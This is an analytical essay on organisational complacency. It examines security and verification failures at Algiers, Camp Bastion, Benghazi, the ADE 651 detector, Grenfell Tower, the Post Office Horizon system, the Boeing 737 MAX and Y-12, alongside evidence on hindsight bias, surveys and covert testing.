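Zacklin's panel recommended administrative measures against six people and disciplinary proceedings against four. The head of the security department had already resigned. Algeria posted more police at UN offices, appointed a security contact in the protocol office and offered land for a new building. The Brahimi panel also wanted UN security officials to have direct access to every host's security services. UN Joint Inspection Unit (2016) concluded that the UN's security system had "unquestionably evolved" since then. This is evidence of reform,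 but it does not show that fewer people died.

The evidence for an older reform is more direct. After the Canal Hotel bombing, the UN began to treat flying glass as a serious hazard. Every window in its Algiers offices had protective film, which the Brahimi panel wrote "undoubtedly reduced" injuries. The UN had fitted this second barrier to its own windows, so it worked even though the bollards were never installed.

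### Camp Bastion, Afghanistan

Late on 14 September 2012, fifteen Taliban fighters in American uniforms got through the perimeter of Camp Bastion unnoticed. They killed two Americans and destroyed six Harrier jets. US Central Command investigated only the American commanders, so its findings do not establish how well British forces performed.

Camp Bastion formed one large complex with the American Camp Leatherneck. Under a 2011 agreement, the Americans protected Leatherneck and the British protected Bastion, including an airfield from which American squadrons flew. The leaders of the American air wing told investigators that they relied on other units for protection, including the British, but they did not know British plans, capabilities or limitations. They had never rehearsed a joint response to an attack on the airfield.

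The British had manned 11 of Bastion's 24 guard towers that night, and the one nearest the breach was empty. American leaders could have found out how many towers were manned by counting them, since Marines regularly ran on the road alongside. But the count might not have worried them, because the Americans also left about half the towers at Leatherneck empty. Security depended on which parts of the fence the guards in the manned towers could see, and only a survey from the towers would have shown that.

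There had been other warnings in July and August, when British patrols found three places where someone had broken through Bastion's fence unseen. The British attributed the breaches to people stealing scrap metal, and the American command accepted this. That explanation may well have been right, but the breaches also showed that fighters could get through the fence unnoticed.

Major General Mark Gurganus, the regional commander, had tried to put the whole complex under one commander, but a joint British and American board refused and higher headquarters did not support him. He had also asked for more guards while his force was shrinking from about 17,000 Marines to 7,000, and his superiors refused. The investigators concluded that he consciously accepted risk. To that extent the thin defences resemble an accepted risk, although the finding does not show that he recorded his reasons at the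 time. However, Gurganus and the commander of the air wing both believed that the British perimeter was adequate without having had anyone assess the forces there, and on that point they were complacent.

After the attack the base manned every tower, improved surveillance and adopted a common defence plan. It gained a single commander that December. The investigators inferred from the speed of these changes that the generals could have made them earlier. Their speed is good evidence that the measures were feasible, but it understates the sacrifices they required, because commanders will give up much more for security after losing six jets than before. It also does not show whether the new defences would have stopped a second raid.

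### Benghazi, Libya

Three days earlier, on 11 September 2012, attackers had overrun the American diplomatic mission in Benghazi and then fired on a nearby CIA site. Four Americans died, including the ambassador, Christopher Stevens. *Diplomatic Security Failure in Benghazi, Libya, September 11, 2012* (Constantine and McMahon, 2023) reports that five American agents were guarding the mission with three armed members of a local militia, three Libyan police officers and five unarmed local guards. Dozens of attackers climbed the front gate and opened it to at least 60 more.

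Libya's transitional government was struggling to control the country and could not have offered much protection. An official American review also found that the United States had never formally notified Libya of the mission. The Americans kept security light so that the sites would not attract attention, but armed groups had already attacked the mission and other foreign targets in the city.

Stevens does not seem to have placed too much trust in the local guards. He sent at least three cables asking for more security staff, and the State Department declined. Security cameras ordered that summer still needed a technical team to install them. Constantine and McMahon call the attack preventable, though they acknowledge there was no specific warning. The charge of complacency therefore applies to officials in Washington, and it depends on whether they refused the requests because they thought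 the local arrangements were good enough or because they knowingly accepted the danger.

Libyan militia members helped the survivors reach the CIA site, and a heavily armed Libyan unit helped evacuate it the next morning. But the Libyan partners' loyalty could not make up for how few of them were at the gate, and their number could have been checked beforehand.

### Why the questions go unasked

A government that admits a site is in danger may frighten away investors and tourists, so its assurances may be little more reliable than those of the landlord who called nearly every site secure. A host can also put pressure on an organisation's own assessments. In Algiers, the phase rating was supposed to be the UN's own judgement, but the team that set it expected trouble with the host if it raised the rating. A check is not independent if the party being examined can penalise the examiner for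 an honest result. An organisation could reduce this pressure by having people outside the country set the rating, although they would know less about local conditions.

Shared responsibility can weaken protection even when no one has a motive to mislead. Suppose a single commander would find a gap in a fence 90% of the time. Two commanders who each searched that carefully and independently would find it 99% of the time. But if each relies on the other and so has only a 60% chance of finding the gap, together they find it 84% of the time, less often than one commander working alone. Two commanders do better than one only if each still has more than a 68% chance of finding it. At Camp Bastion, the air wing's leaders did not look at the British defences.

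Asking a host about its defences can also sound like an accusation. In May 2007 the UN asked Algeria for help finding new offices, citing its needs for "space, parking and access". According to UN staff, the UN used the word "access" because the government was sensitive about security. The wording avoided offence but hid the urgency of the request. Algeria agreed to the move but offered no building.

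An official who asks a host government for more protection faces the awkwardness at once, whereas the benefit may never be visible. The UN's designated official in Algiers was also reluctant to ask his own superiors for help, because he thought headquarters would see it as a sign of weak management. The Brahimi panel suggested that the Secretary-General raise security in all his conversations with senior officials of member states. If he raises it with everyone, no government has reason to feel singled out. A company or an army could achieve the same by writing an annual joint exercise into its original agreement with the host, before either side has anything to be embarrassed about.

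## Official inquiries: sellers' claims that were not checked

Buyers can usually test a seller's claims more easily than a foreign company can test the host country's army. A police force about to spend millions on bomb detectors can hide some explosive and see whether the device finds it, whereas a gas company in Algeria cannot arrange a real raid to test the soldiers protecting it. Iraq's Interior Ministry, the firms that refurbished a London tower block, the British Post Office and the American aviation regulator all relied on makers' claims that they or others could have tested. Hundreds of people died, and others went to prison for thefts that never happened.

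Whether the seller lied is a separate question from whether the buyer neglected to check, since an honest seller can be mistaken and a doctored test report can fool a careful buyer. A fraud trial mostly concerns what the seller knew, so it leaves the buyer's conduct largely unexamined. British public inquiries examine the conduct of both, but by law they cannot determine criminal or civil liability.

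### The ADE 651 bomb detector

James McCormick, a British businessman, claimed that his ADE 651 could detect explosives, drugs and banknotes from kilometres away. The device was a plastic grip with a swivelling antenna. The user inserted a card supposedly programmed for one substance, and the antenna was meant to swing towards that substance. The device had no battery and supposedly ran on the user's static electricity. Judge Richard Hone, who sentenced McCormick, described it as a copy of a failed American golf ball detector. According to Hone (2013), in *R -v- James McCormick*, each device cost less than $50 to make, and McCormick sold more than 7,000 of them for between $2,500 and $30,000 each.

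A buyer could have exposed the device in an afternoon with ten identical boxes. The buyer would hide a small charge in one box and ask the operator to find it, ten times in all. A worthless device should find the charge about once, and the chance of it succeeding five or more times by luck is about one in 600. A device that works nine times in ten would almost certainly succeed at least five times. Nobody in the room can know which box holds the charge during the test, because an antenna on a loose swivel follows slight hand movements, including those the operator does not notice.

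Sandia, an American national laboratory, had already tested several similar products and found none better than chance. The U.S. Navy had also tested one called Sniffex, which failed to react when two trucks carrying half a ton of explosives passed within 20 feet. The U.S. military still bought eight of them, so a good test is of little use if buyers don't receive the result.

Major General Jihad al-Jabiri, who ran the Iraqi Interior Ministry's directorate for combating explosives, said he did not care whether the ADE 651 was magic or science as long as it detected bombs, but he did not properly test whether it did. He challenged a New York Times reporter to try the device on weapons that he had placed in plain view. It did nothing for the reporter but worked for a policeman. A useless device would have passed this demonstration as easily as a good one, because the policeman could see where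 the weapons were. Skeptic's *Those Damn Magic Sticks* recounts that a guard and a driver for the New York Times had earlier taken two rifles and ammunition through nine Baghdad checkpoints that used the device, and nobody found them.

Al-Jabiri may have had other reasons to avoid a real test. Corruption Tracker's *The worldwide fake bomb detector scam* reports that he later received a four-year prison sentence for corruption. The price also suggests corruption, since Iraq paid up to $60,000 for some of the devices, according to Bend Bulletin's *Iraqis’ bomb detectors seen as all but useless*. If he profited from the purchase, complacency does not explain why he left the device untested. The term better describes his superiors, who let one directorate choose the device, defend it and judge whether it worked. It may also describe some of the other customers, who included Belgium, Niger and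 Saudi Arabia, according to Los Angeles Times' *British man gets 10 years in jail for selling fake bomb detectors* (2013), but the trial did not examine how they decided to buy.

The device was publicly discredited before the case reached court. DefenceTalk's *Iraq explosives detection gadget does not work* reports that in 2009 an American general responsible for training Iraqi forces said he had no confidence in the device. That October, bombers had brought almost two tonnes of explosives into central Baghdad and killed 153 people. The BBC then asked a computer scientist at Cambridge to open some of the programming cards. He softened the glue on a hotplate, cut the layers apart and found an anti-theft tag of the kind that shops attach to goods. He explained on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, that the tag had no chip and could not store information about any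 substance. In January 2010 police arrested McCormick, and Britain banned exports of the device to Iraq and Afghanistan.

In April 2013 a jury convicted him of three counts of fraud, finding that he knew the devices did not work. He received the maximum sentence of ten years. Hone accepted that nobody could prove the device had caused a particular death, partly because Iraqi checkpoints also used other equipment, but he thought it had in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries. The conviction did not end the device's use. PBS's *The bomb detectors that didnt work in Baghdad* describes renewed public anger about the wands after a suicide bombing in 2016.

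### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building with combustible foam insulation and, over it, panels with a polyethylene core. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, named "systematic dishonesty" by the makers of these products as a very significant reason the products were on the tower.

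In the main British fire test for such walls, BS 8414, a laboratory builds a full-size section of wall, lights a fire at its base and measures how the flames spread. The result applies only to that exact combination of panel, insulation, cavity and fixings. The makers often used a result for one wall to sell products for other walls.

Arconic made the panels, called Reynobond 55 PE. Builders could rivet them flat or, as at Grenfell Tower, fold them into box-like cassettes that hung from rails. The inquiry found that Arconic knew from its own tests that cassettes behaved far more dangerously in a fire than riveted panels, and hid this from the market for years.

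Celotex made most of the insulation. In 2014 it passed the BS 8414 test with a wall that contained fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards at critical points. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, carried out the test but left the boards out of its report, and the inquiry concluded that BRE had been complicit. A third company, Kingspan, supplied a small part of the insulation, a foam called K15. For years Kingspan relied on a successful test from 2005, although it had since changed the product and later tests had gone disastrously.

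Choosing which results to publish can make a poor product look good even if every published result is true. Suppose a wall passes a fire test one time in five. A maker who tests it five times has a 67% chance of at least one pass, and can show customers a genuine report of that pass. A customer who sees only the pass cannot tell this wall from one that passes every time. The number of tests and what changed between them therefore matter as much as the certificate.

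Architects and builders mostly relied on certificates from two organisations. The British Board of Agrément (BBA) certified Reynobond 55 PE and K15, and Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents councils' building inspectors, certified the Celotex insulation and K15. The inquiry wrote that by the time of the refurbishment such certificates had become "a powerful marketing tool". It found that both bodies had failed to make sure their statements were accurate and based on test evidence. The BBA needed fees from the manufacturers it had to be strict with, and it managed this conflict badly. The inquiry also criticised the United Kingdom Accreditation Service for not properly monitoring the certification bodies it was supposed to supervise. An architect could therefore see a claim supported by a laboratory, a certificate and an accredited certifier, although most of the information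 came from the manufacturer.

The deceit does not excuse everyone who relied on these documents. A reader of the BRE's report could not have discovered the hidden boards. But the wall that Celotex tested had cement-based outer panels, while the one at Grenfell had panels with a plastic core, so anyone who compared the two walls and understood the test would have seen that the result did not apply. The architect, the main contractor, the cladding contractor and the fire consultant could all have raised this. The inquiry found that those who chose the materials did not understand the rules and guidance well enough, and that each thought someone else was responsible for the wall's safety. The council's building inspectors approved the work.

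The government had better information than any of them. In 2001 it had commissioned a fire test on a wall with similar panels, which burned violently, but it did not publish the result. The companies' test reports and emails came to light mainly after the fire, when the inquiry could demand them.

Arconic denies that it sold an unsafe product, and the inquiry's findings are not criminal verdicts, but they draw on the companies' own documents and sworn evidence from their staff. On that evidence, the makers were dishonest, and the certifiers and the project team also failed to make checks they could have made.

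### The Post Office's Horizon system

Fujitsu developed the Horizon accounting system for the British Post Office, which installed it in branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall in a branch, the Post Office treated it as a real loss. It made postmasters repay the money and in many cases prosecuted them. The central claim was that Horizon's figures were reliable enough to prove theft.

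According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that bugs in Horizon could produce losses and gains that existed only in the accounts. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as the system was in place. The Post Office rejected their complaints for years and, between 2000 and 2013, brought prosecutions in England and Wales that relied on Horizon data. Many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted. By June 2025, about 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation.

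A system can be very accurate and still be poor evidence of theft. In an invented example, 10,000 branches each make 200 transactions a day on 300 days a year, and the software gets one transaction in ten million wrong, which produces 60 errors a year. If half of these appear as missing money, and ten postmasters a year steal, then the software causes 30 of the 40 unexplained shortfalls. An executive could truthfully be told that the system is 99.99999% accurate, but that figure would not help a court decide which of the 40 postmasters had stolen money.

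The Post Office could have found this out by asking outside specialists to reconstruct a sample of disputed accounts from the underlying transaction records. Postmasters could not easily do this themselves. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* notes that Fujitsu controlled important technical evidence that the prosecutions depended on. Fujitsu therefore supplied both the figures and much of the expertise for judging them. Each conviction also made an honest check more awkward, because finding a serious bug would have cast doubt on earlier cases too.

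The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that a number of senior and less senior Post Office employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the first version of Horizon could make such errors, so it would be too generous to describe all this as misplaced trust in a supplier. The four conditions for complacency fit well for those who should have known but did not. The complaints gave them a reason to check, a check was possible, and they relied on the software's supposed accuracy without making one. Anyone who did know was not complacent, because they held no mistaken belief and let other people act on figures that they knew might be false. The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* recalls that Paula Vennells, a former chief executive, told the inquiry she had been "too trusting", a defence that places her among those who did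 not know.

The inquiry has not yet published the evidence that would sort individuals into these groups. Its 2025 volume mainly concerns compensation and the harm to victims. In July 2026, Sir Wyn Williams announced that the remaining five volumes were still some months from completion and would appear together (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). The people he intends to criticise have a legal right to respond first. Fujitsu (2025) has apologised for its role in the postmasters' suffering, but this does not establish what it told the Post Office, or when. The police are also still investigating, and by May 2026 they had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

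The postmasters who bore the losses brought the truth to light. In 2009, Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them, and they and others formed a campaign group. About 555 claimants later took the Post Office to the High Court, where a judge accepted their main arguments in 2019. By then, some had been complaining for well over a decade.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, must certify a new airliner before airlines can fly it. For the 737 MAX, Boeing employees acting as the FAA's authorised representatives did much of the safety analysis and certification work. Barkett and colleagues, who summarise a congressional investigation, treat this as a case of trust between the two organisations replacing independent verification.

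For the 737 MAX, Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, it added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. Each change was assessed as acceptable. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the changes looking small, because airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots if the MAX counted as a variant of the existing 737.

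A single sensor matters because rare faults happen regularly across a large fleet. If, for illustration, a sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flights, a fleet that makes 2,000 flights a day will get such a reading every 50 days on average. Someone therefore had to find out how crews would respond. The FAA could have tested this by putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator and feeding the system a false reading without warning them.

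Regulators delegate openly and deliberately, because manufacturers employ most of the people who understand a new aircraft in detail, and because regulators would need far more staff than they have to check every part themselves. Decades of generally successful cooperation seemed to support the arrangement. In that sense the FAA had accepted a risk, but deciding to delegate in general is different from deciding how dangerous a particular system is. The FAA also had warnings from inside. The congressional investigators found that its managers had overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns about certification.

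In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after MCAS reacted to faulty sensor data and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA told airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the problem, but let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second one.

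The congressional investigators criticised Boeing as well as the FAA, finding that the company had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the regulator, airlines and pilots. In January 2021, in an agreement with the U.S. Justice Department in a separate criminal case, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year. Boeing's admission helps explain why some FAA staff did not know how powerful the system had become, but not why an agency with its own engineers depended so heavily on the manufacturer to tell it.

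### Why nobody made the check

The people who could have tested these products were seldom the ones in danger. Officials in Baghdad did not have to use the wand at checkpoints, and the architect of Grenfell Tower did not live there. The Post Office even stood to gain from Horizon's errors, because postmasters paid it for losses that had not occurred. Buyers have a strong reason to test a claim if they would suffer from its being false. When the harm would fall on tenants, passengers or staff instead, that reason has to come from law, contract or professional duty.

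Manufacturers also paid for the fire tests and certificates on which others relied, and Boeing paid the staff who checked its aircraft for the FAA. A maker can usually decide what to submit for testing and whether to try again after a failure, and may take its business elsewhere if a certifier is too strict. The results can still have value, because a laboratory has a reputation to protect and an engineer may be scrupulous whoever pays the salary.

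Testing also becomes less attractive after a purchase. A police force that finds detectors useless before buying 1,500 of them saves its money. If it finds out afterwards, it has wasted the money and endangered its own officers, and whoever signed the contract will have to explain why. For the Post Office, this problem grew worse with every prosecution. An organisation that wants an honest result should therefore test a product before buying it, and give later tests to people who had no part in the decision.

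### What a proportionate check looks like

An organisation is not complacent merely because it takes a seller's word, since no buyer can test everything. A hospital uses thousands of products, and most of its suppliers' claims are true. Testing every product would use up money it needs for patients. Certificates exist so that buyers do not each have to repeat the same test.

It does not follow that every claim deserves the same trust. A check is worth making, in purely financial terms, when

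P(claim is false) × P(check reveals it) × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a hospital can test either a paint that may fade or a fire door that may not hold back smoke. Each test costs £10,000 and would reveal a false claim by the seller 80% of the time. The paint has a 10% chance of fading, which would cost £5,000 to put right, so testing it would save only £400 on average. A faulty door might contribute to a loss of £20 million, so testing it is worth the cost if there is more than a 1 in 1,600 chance that the seller's claim is false. The hospital therefore has good reason to test the door even if it trusts the seller a great deal.

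The hospital can start with the claims that would kill people or send them to prison if they were false, and identify which of them rest only on the seller's word. It can do this without knowing precisely how honest the seller is. For the products in these four cases, few checks would have been needed.

| Claim | Check | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| The ADE 651 finds explosives | Hide a charge in one of ten boxes, ten times | Police officers who had no part in the purchase |
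| The insulation is safe on this tall building | Compare the tested wall with the planned one, and test the planned one if they differ | A fire engineer and a laboratory that the maker does not pay |
| Horizon's shortfalls are real losses | Reconstruct a sample of disputed accounts | Specialists from outside the Post Office and Fujitsu |
| Crews can cope if MCAS receives false data | Simulate a sensor failure without warning the pilots | The FAA's own engineers and test staff |

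These checks differ greatly in cost. A police force can arrange the boxes in a day, while a full-size fire test is a substantial expense for one refurbishment. Small buyers can share that expense. If a hundred housing associations want to use the same wall design, they can commission one test together, choose the laboratory and receive every result, including the failures. A mistake in that test would affect all hundred, so they should spend more on getting it right than any of them would have spent alone.

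An independent check protects against honest mistakes as well as fraud. Engineers tend to test their own designs for the faults they thought of, so they may overlook the same fault in both the design and the test. An outsider is more likely to try something the designers did not expect. The outsider still needs access to the product and its records, and enough skill to understand them. A regulator that has delegated most of its work may lack that access or skill.

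A check also covers only the version tested. Kingspan changed its foam after a successful fire test, and Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. A contract can require the seller to report such changes and pay for a new test by a tester the buyer chooses. If the buyer decides a new test is not worth the money, it can record the decision and its reasons, as it would for any other accepted risk.

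## Are the cases typical? Surveys, audits and covert tests

Official inquiries follow disasters, so they cannot show how often a belief in a low threat was correct. To learn whether unchecked beliefs are common and dangerous, researchers would need to know how many organisations check such a belief, how many do not, and how many in each group later come to serious harm. The inquiries into Manda Bay, In Amenas and Grenfell Tower describe organisations that did not check and came to harm, but they do not give any of these figures.

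### How knowing the outcome changes the evidence

Members of an inquiry also know the outcome, which affects how they read the documents. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, first published in 1975) describes three experiments that measured this effect.

In the first, Israeli students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, followed by four possible outcomes. One group read nothing more. Four other groups each read an extra sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had happened, so three of the four groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage. Students who had not been told an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among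 students told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In all of them, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened, by an average of 11 percentage points.

Part of that rise could be sensible, because someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare. The second experiment addressed this by asking 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates were still 9 points too high. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. The guesses were about 9 points higher among students who had been told an outcome than among those who had not. Members of an inquiry have much the same task as the students in the third experiment when they judge what a commander could have foreseen.

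FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful repeat of Fischhoff's second experiment, with 890 people, and two failures, one from 2025. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so these failures cast more doubt on Fischhoff's exact figures than on the bias itself.

His figures suggest a moderate distortion. On average, learning that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Someone who would have given an attack a 10% chance beforehand would give it 18% afterwards, or 28% at the largest effect he found. A shift of that size could make a defensible decision look careless, but it is too small to make a remote danger look obvious.

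Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter, which is more troubling for inquiries. Fischhoff's students rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Those who thought the British had won rated the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses at 5.8, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had described the same problem in her 1962 book on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. In a passage that Fischhoff quotes, she wrote that "after the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear", but that before the event it has conflicting meanings. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his early research, Fischhoff credits her with showing how the bias led people to blame the naval commander, Kimmel, for missing signals that were "buried in noise".

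The noise is all the other reports from the time that pointed elsewhere. The second Manda Bay review found eight relevant intelligence reports from before the day of the attack. Suppose analysts had eight equally vague reports about each of twenty bases. Before the attack, they would have had 160 reports and no reason to reinforce Manda Bay ahead of the other nineteen. Afterwards, an investigator who asked for everything on Manda Bay would receive eight reports that all seemed to predict the attack, and would have no reason to request the other 152.

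An inquiry could guard against this by requesting the same kind of file for a similar base that was not attacked. If that file is just as alarming, the warnings at the attacked base were weak evidence. An inquiry doesn't need this comparison when an assessment was skipped, as one was before the UN returned to Baghdad.

### What British organisations check

Surveys avoid selecting cases by their outcome, since they include organisations that nobody has attacked. The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) covers 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities. Only 15% of the businesses had formally reviewed the cyber security risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% had looked at the wider supply chain. For charities the figures were 9% and 4%. The overall figures have been fairly stable since the question first appeared in the 2019/2020 survey.

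| Size of business | Reviewed immediate suppliers | Reviewed wider supply chain | Identified a breach or attack in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 12% | 5% | 42% |
| Small | 22% | 10% | 46% |
| Medium | 30% | 13% | 65% |
| Large | 48% | 24% | 69% |

Only 155 large businesses took part, so the 48% figure for them has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Even so, most British businesses clearly do not formally review their suppliers, and neither do many of the large ones.

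The survey also asked what part cyber security played when businesses bought software, which bears more directly on the belief behind the missing checks. 38% chose the answer that it was not a major concern because they bought from established companies, and a further 12% did not consider it at all. A company's reputation is some evidence of a good product, because an established company has more to lose from selling a bad one, but Fujitsu and Boeing were also established companies when they sold faulty products.

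These figures do not measure complacency as the four conditions define it. A firm that has not reviewed its suppliers may have had no reason to, or may have recorded a decision that a review was not worth the money. For a very small firm, that decision is often sensible. The median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0, and only the most expensive 5% of cases cost about £4,000 or more. If a shop has a 5% yearly chance of losing £4,000 through a supplier, a review that halved that chance would save it an average of £100 a year. DSIT and the Home Office caution that a survey of this size captures rare and very expensive incidents poorly, so the calculation applies better to a corner shop than to a hospital supplier.

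Few of the surveyed businesses without cyber insurance openly gave a low threat as their reason. Only 13% saw no need or no relevant risk, while 39% had not heard of such insurance and 34% said that it was not a budget priority. But a manager who calls insurance a low priority has usually made some estimate of the threat, as the Louvre's managers did when they scheduled their security work for 2032.

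Interviews add detail to the percentages. A medium-sized wholesale or retail business adopted a new customer database even though an employee had pointed out that it did not support multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. This was an accepted risk if a manager weighed the danger and wrote down the reasons, but the interview does not show whether that happened. A large property company, by contrast, had begun requiring new suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials Plus, a government-backed certificate that involves an outside technical assessment. Its representative valued the certificate because it was "not just self-reported".

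The table does not show whether checking suppliers prevents harm. The businesses that check most also report the most attacks, probably because they tend to be large, and large businesses attract more attackers and notice more attacks. The survey counts only attacks that the business identified, and a business that checks nothing may also notice little. A fair comparison would follow businesses of similar size and trade for several years and count only the incidents that came through a supplier.

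### Tests that nobody announces

Covert tests measure how staff perform when they do not know they are being tested, which a questionnaire cannot do. At American airports, for example, undercover testers have tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through checkpoints run by the Transportation Security Administration. The screeners are searching for a rare target among ordinary bags at ordinary speed, so the low-prevalence effect applies as it would with a real smuggler. Because the testers know how many attempts they made, they can calculate a failure rate instead of only describing individual failures.

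Small tests give imprecise estimates of failure rates. If screeners miss two of twenty test items, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 1% to 32%. The result also depends on who does the testing. A tester who knows the checkpoint's procedures will get more past it than a careless passenger carrying a knife, and better represents a terrorist who has studied the checkpoint.

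Even a precise failure rate measures only how vulnerable a checkpoint is, not how many people are trying to smuggle bombs through it. A checkpoint could fail most of its tests for years without an attack. A failed test does not prove complacency either, because managers who order tests are checking their assumptions. They become complacent if they see the results and carry on as if the checkpoint worked, without anyone having accepted the risk.

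Most British businesses have no such test results. DSIT and the Home Office found that 22% had tested their staff in the previous year, for instance with fake phishing emails. 13% had carried out or commissioned penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the organisation's computers. 18% had audited their systems for vulnerabilities, though some used only their own staff, which is weaker verification than an outside audit.

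### What a review of 33 studies adds

Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance from a single disaster, the loss of Challenger, and other researchers have since applied it to many industries. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) covers 33 publications, including 14 on healthcare and others on oil, nuclear power, aviation, railways and firefighting. Recurring themes included pressure to produce, poorly designed procedures, leaders' example, and a lack of bad consequences when people broke the rules. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector examined, and suggest that the dynamics are structural in organisations that manage risk under competitive pressure.

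The review's method does not support such a strong conclusion. In February 2021, Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for phrases such as "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization". They found 147 publications and removed those that were off the subject, unavailable, or concerned only with the shuttle disasters. The remaining papers were by people who already found the concept useful, so the review can show that the problem occurs in many industries, but not how common it is.

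Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge other limits. One person coded all the texts, and the team did not use a formal tool to grade the quality of the studies because many were conceptual articles or case studies, which such tools do not fit. By their count, 21 of the 33 relied on secondary data. They call their model preliminary and untested. Barkett and colleagues concede that their three case studies establish how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure".

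The review does repeat some figures from NASA that include the successes. Before Challenger, 14 of the previous 24 shuttle missions had shown erosion of the main O-rings, and all 14 had returned safely. Before Columbia, the shuttle had shed insulating foam on at least 30 missions. These records were weak evidence of safety. Under the formula for quiet years, 14 safe flights with erosion are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 19% on each such flight, and 30 with foam loss with a chance of nearly 10%. Both bounds assume that the flights were alike, but Challenger's last launch was in unusually cold weather.

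The review describes another NASA study, in which Dillon, Tinsley and two colleagues tracked the anomalies reported on each mission. Reports became less frequent in the years before each disaster. The researchers think people had stopped regarding some problems as anomalies. Their explanation fits what Vaughan found in the documents, but the trend alone does not prove it, because repairs would also reduce the number of reports.

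The surveys and reviews support the claim that organisations often leave reassuring beliefs unchecked, at least about their suppliers. They provide very little evidence of how often this leads to harm, partly because serious harm is rare. Suppose that over ten years it strikes 1% of organisations that check their beliefs and 2% of those that do not. Researchers would have to follow about 2,300 organisations of each kind for all ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By counting near misses and minor losses, they could follow fewer organisations, but only if both groups recorded these events equally well.

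### The cost of too many alarms

An organisation can also err by treating every threat as serious. In the earlier depot example, guards and a fence cost $1 million a year and saved an average of $50,000 a year when the yearly chance of a raid was one in a thousand. A company that protected a thousand such depots would spend $1 billion a year to avoid an average of $50 million in losses. It would also have less money to protect sites where the danger was real.

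Excessive caution may lead to complacency. Heimann, who studied repeated failures in risky technologies, argued that organisations tend to start with strict precautions, according to a review by Sedlar and colleagues. Because accidents are then rare, managers start cutting precautions that seem wasteful and continue until something fails. Alarms can also make people complacent. The review reports that on some railway journeys, drivers routinely pass one cautionary signal after another without seeing a clear one, and these signals have become much less effective as warnings.

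The most striking example is a break-in at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three protesters cut through three fences and defaced the uranium building. One was an 82-year-old nun, and they sang and chanted until a single guard arrived 20 minutes later, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the watchdog group POGO. Y-12 had planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

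The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the sensors had worked and that staff knew immediately that several alarms had gone off. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another checked with a movable camera, which policy did not allow for this purpose, and failed to notice the protesters although they appeared in the picture. Officers who heard the protesters hammering on the wall assumed they were maintenance workers, who they said often came at night without notice.

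POGO attributes the response to routine false alarms, which it says led staff to ignore the real ones. The inspector general reported only that a senior security official thought false alarms, combined with too many compensatory measures, may have made the guards complacent. A compensatory measure is a substitute for broken equipment, such as sending an officer to check a place that a camera no longer covers. The explanation is plausible, but the inquiry gives no count of false alarms and nobody has measured their effect.

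Some invented figures show why it is plausible. If a site has ten false alarms a day and one real intrusion in ten years, an officer who dismisses every alarm will be wrong about once in 36,500 times. Sending someone to check each alarm for ten minutes would take about 6,100 hours per intruder. Checking each one on a working camera for 15 seconds would take about 150 hours. At Y-12, a fixed camera covering the place where the protesters got in had been out of service for about six months, so every false alarm took longer to check and was more tempting to dismiss.

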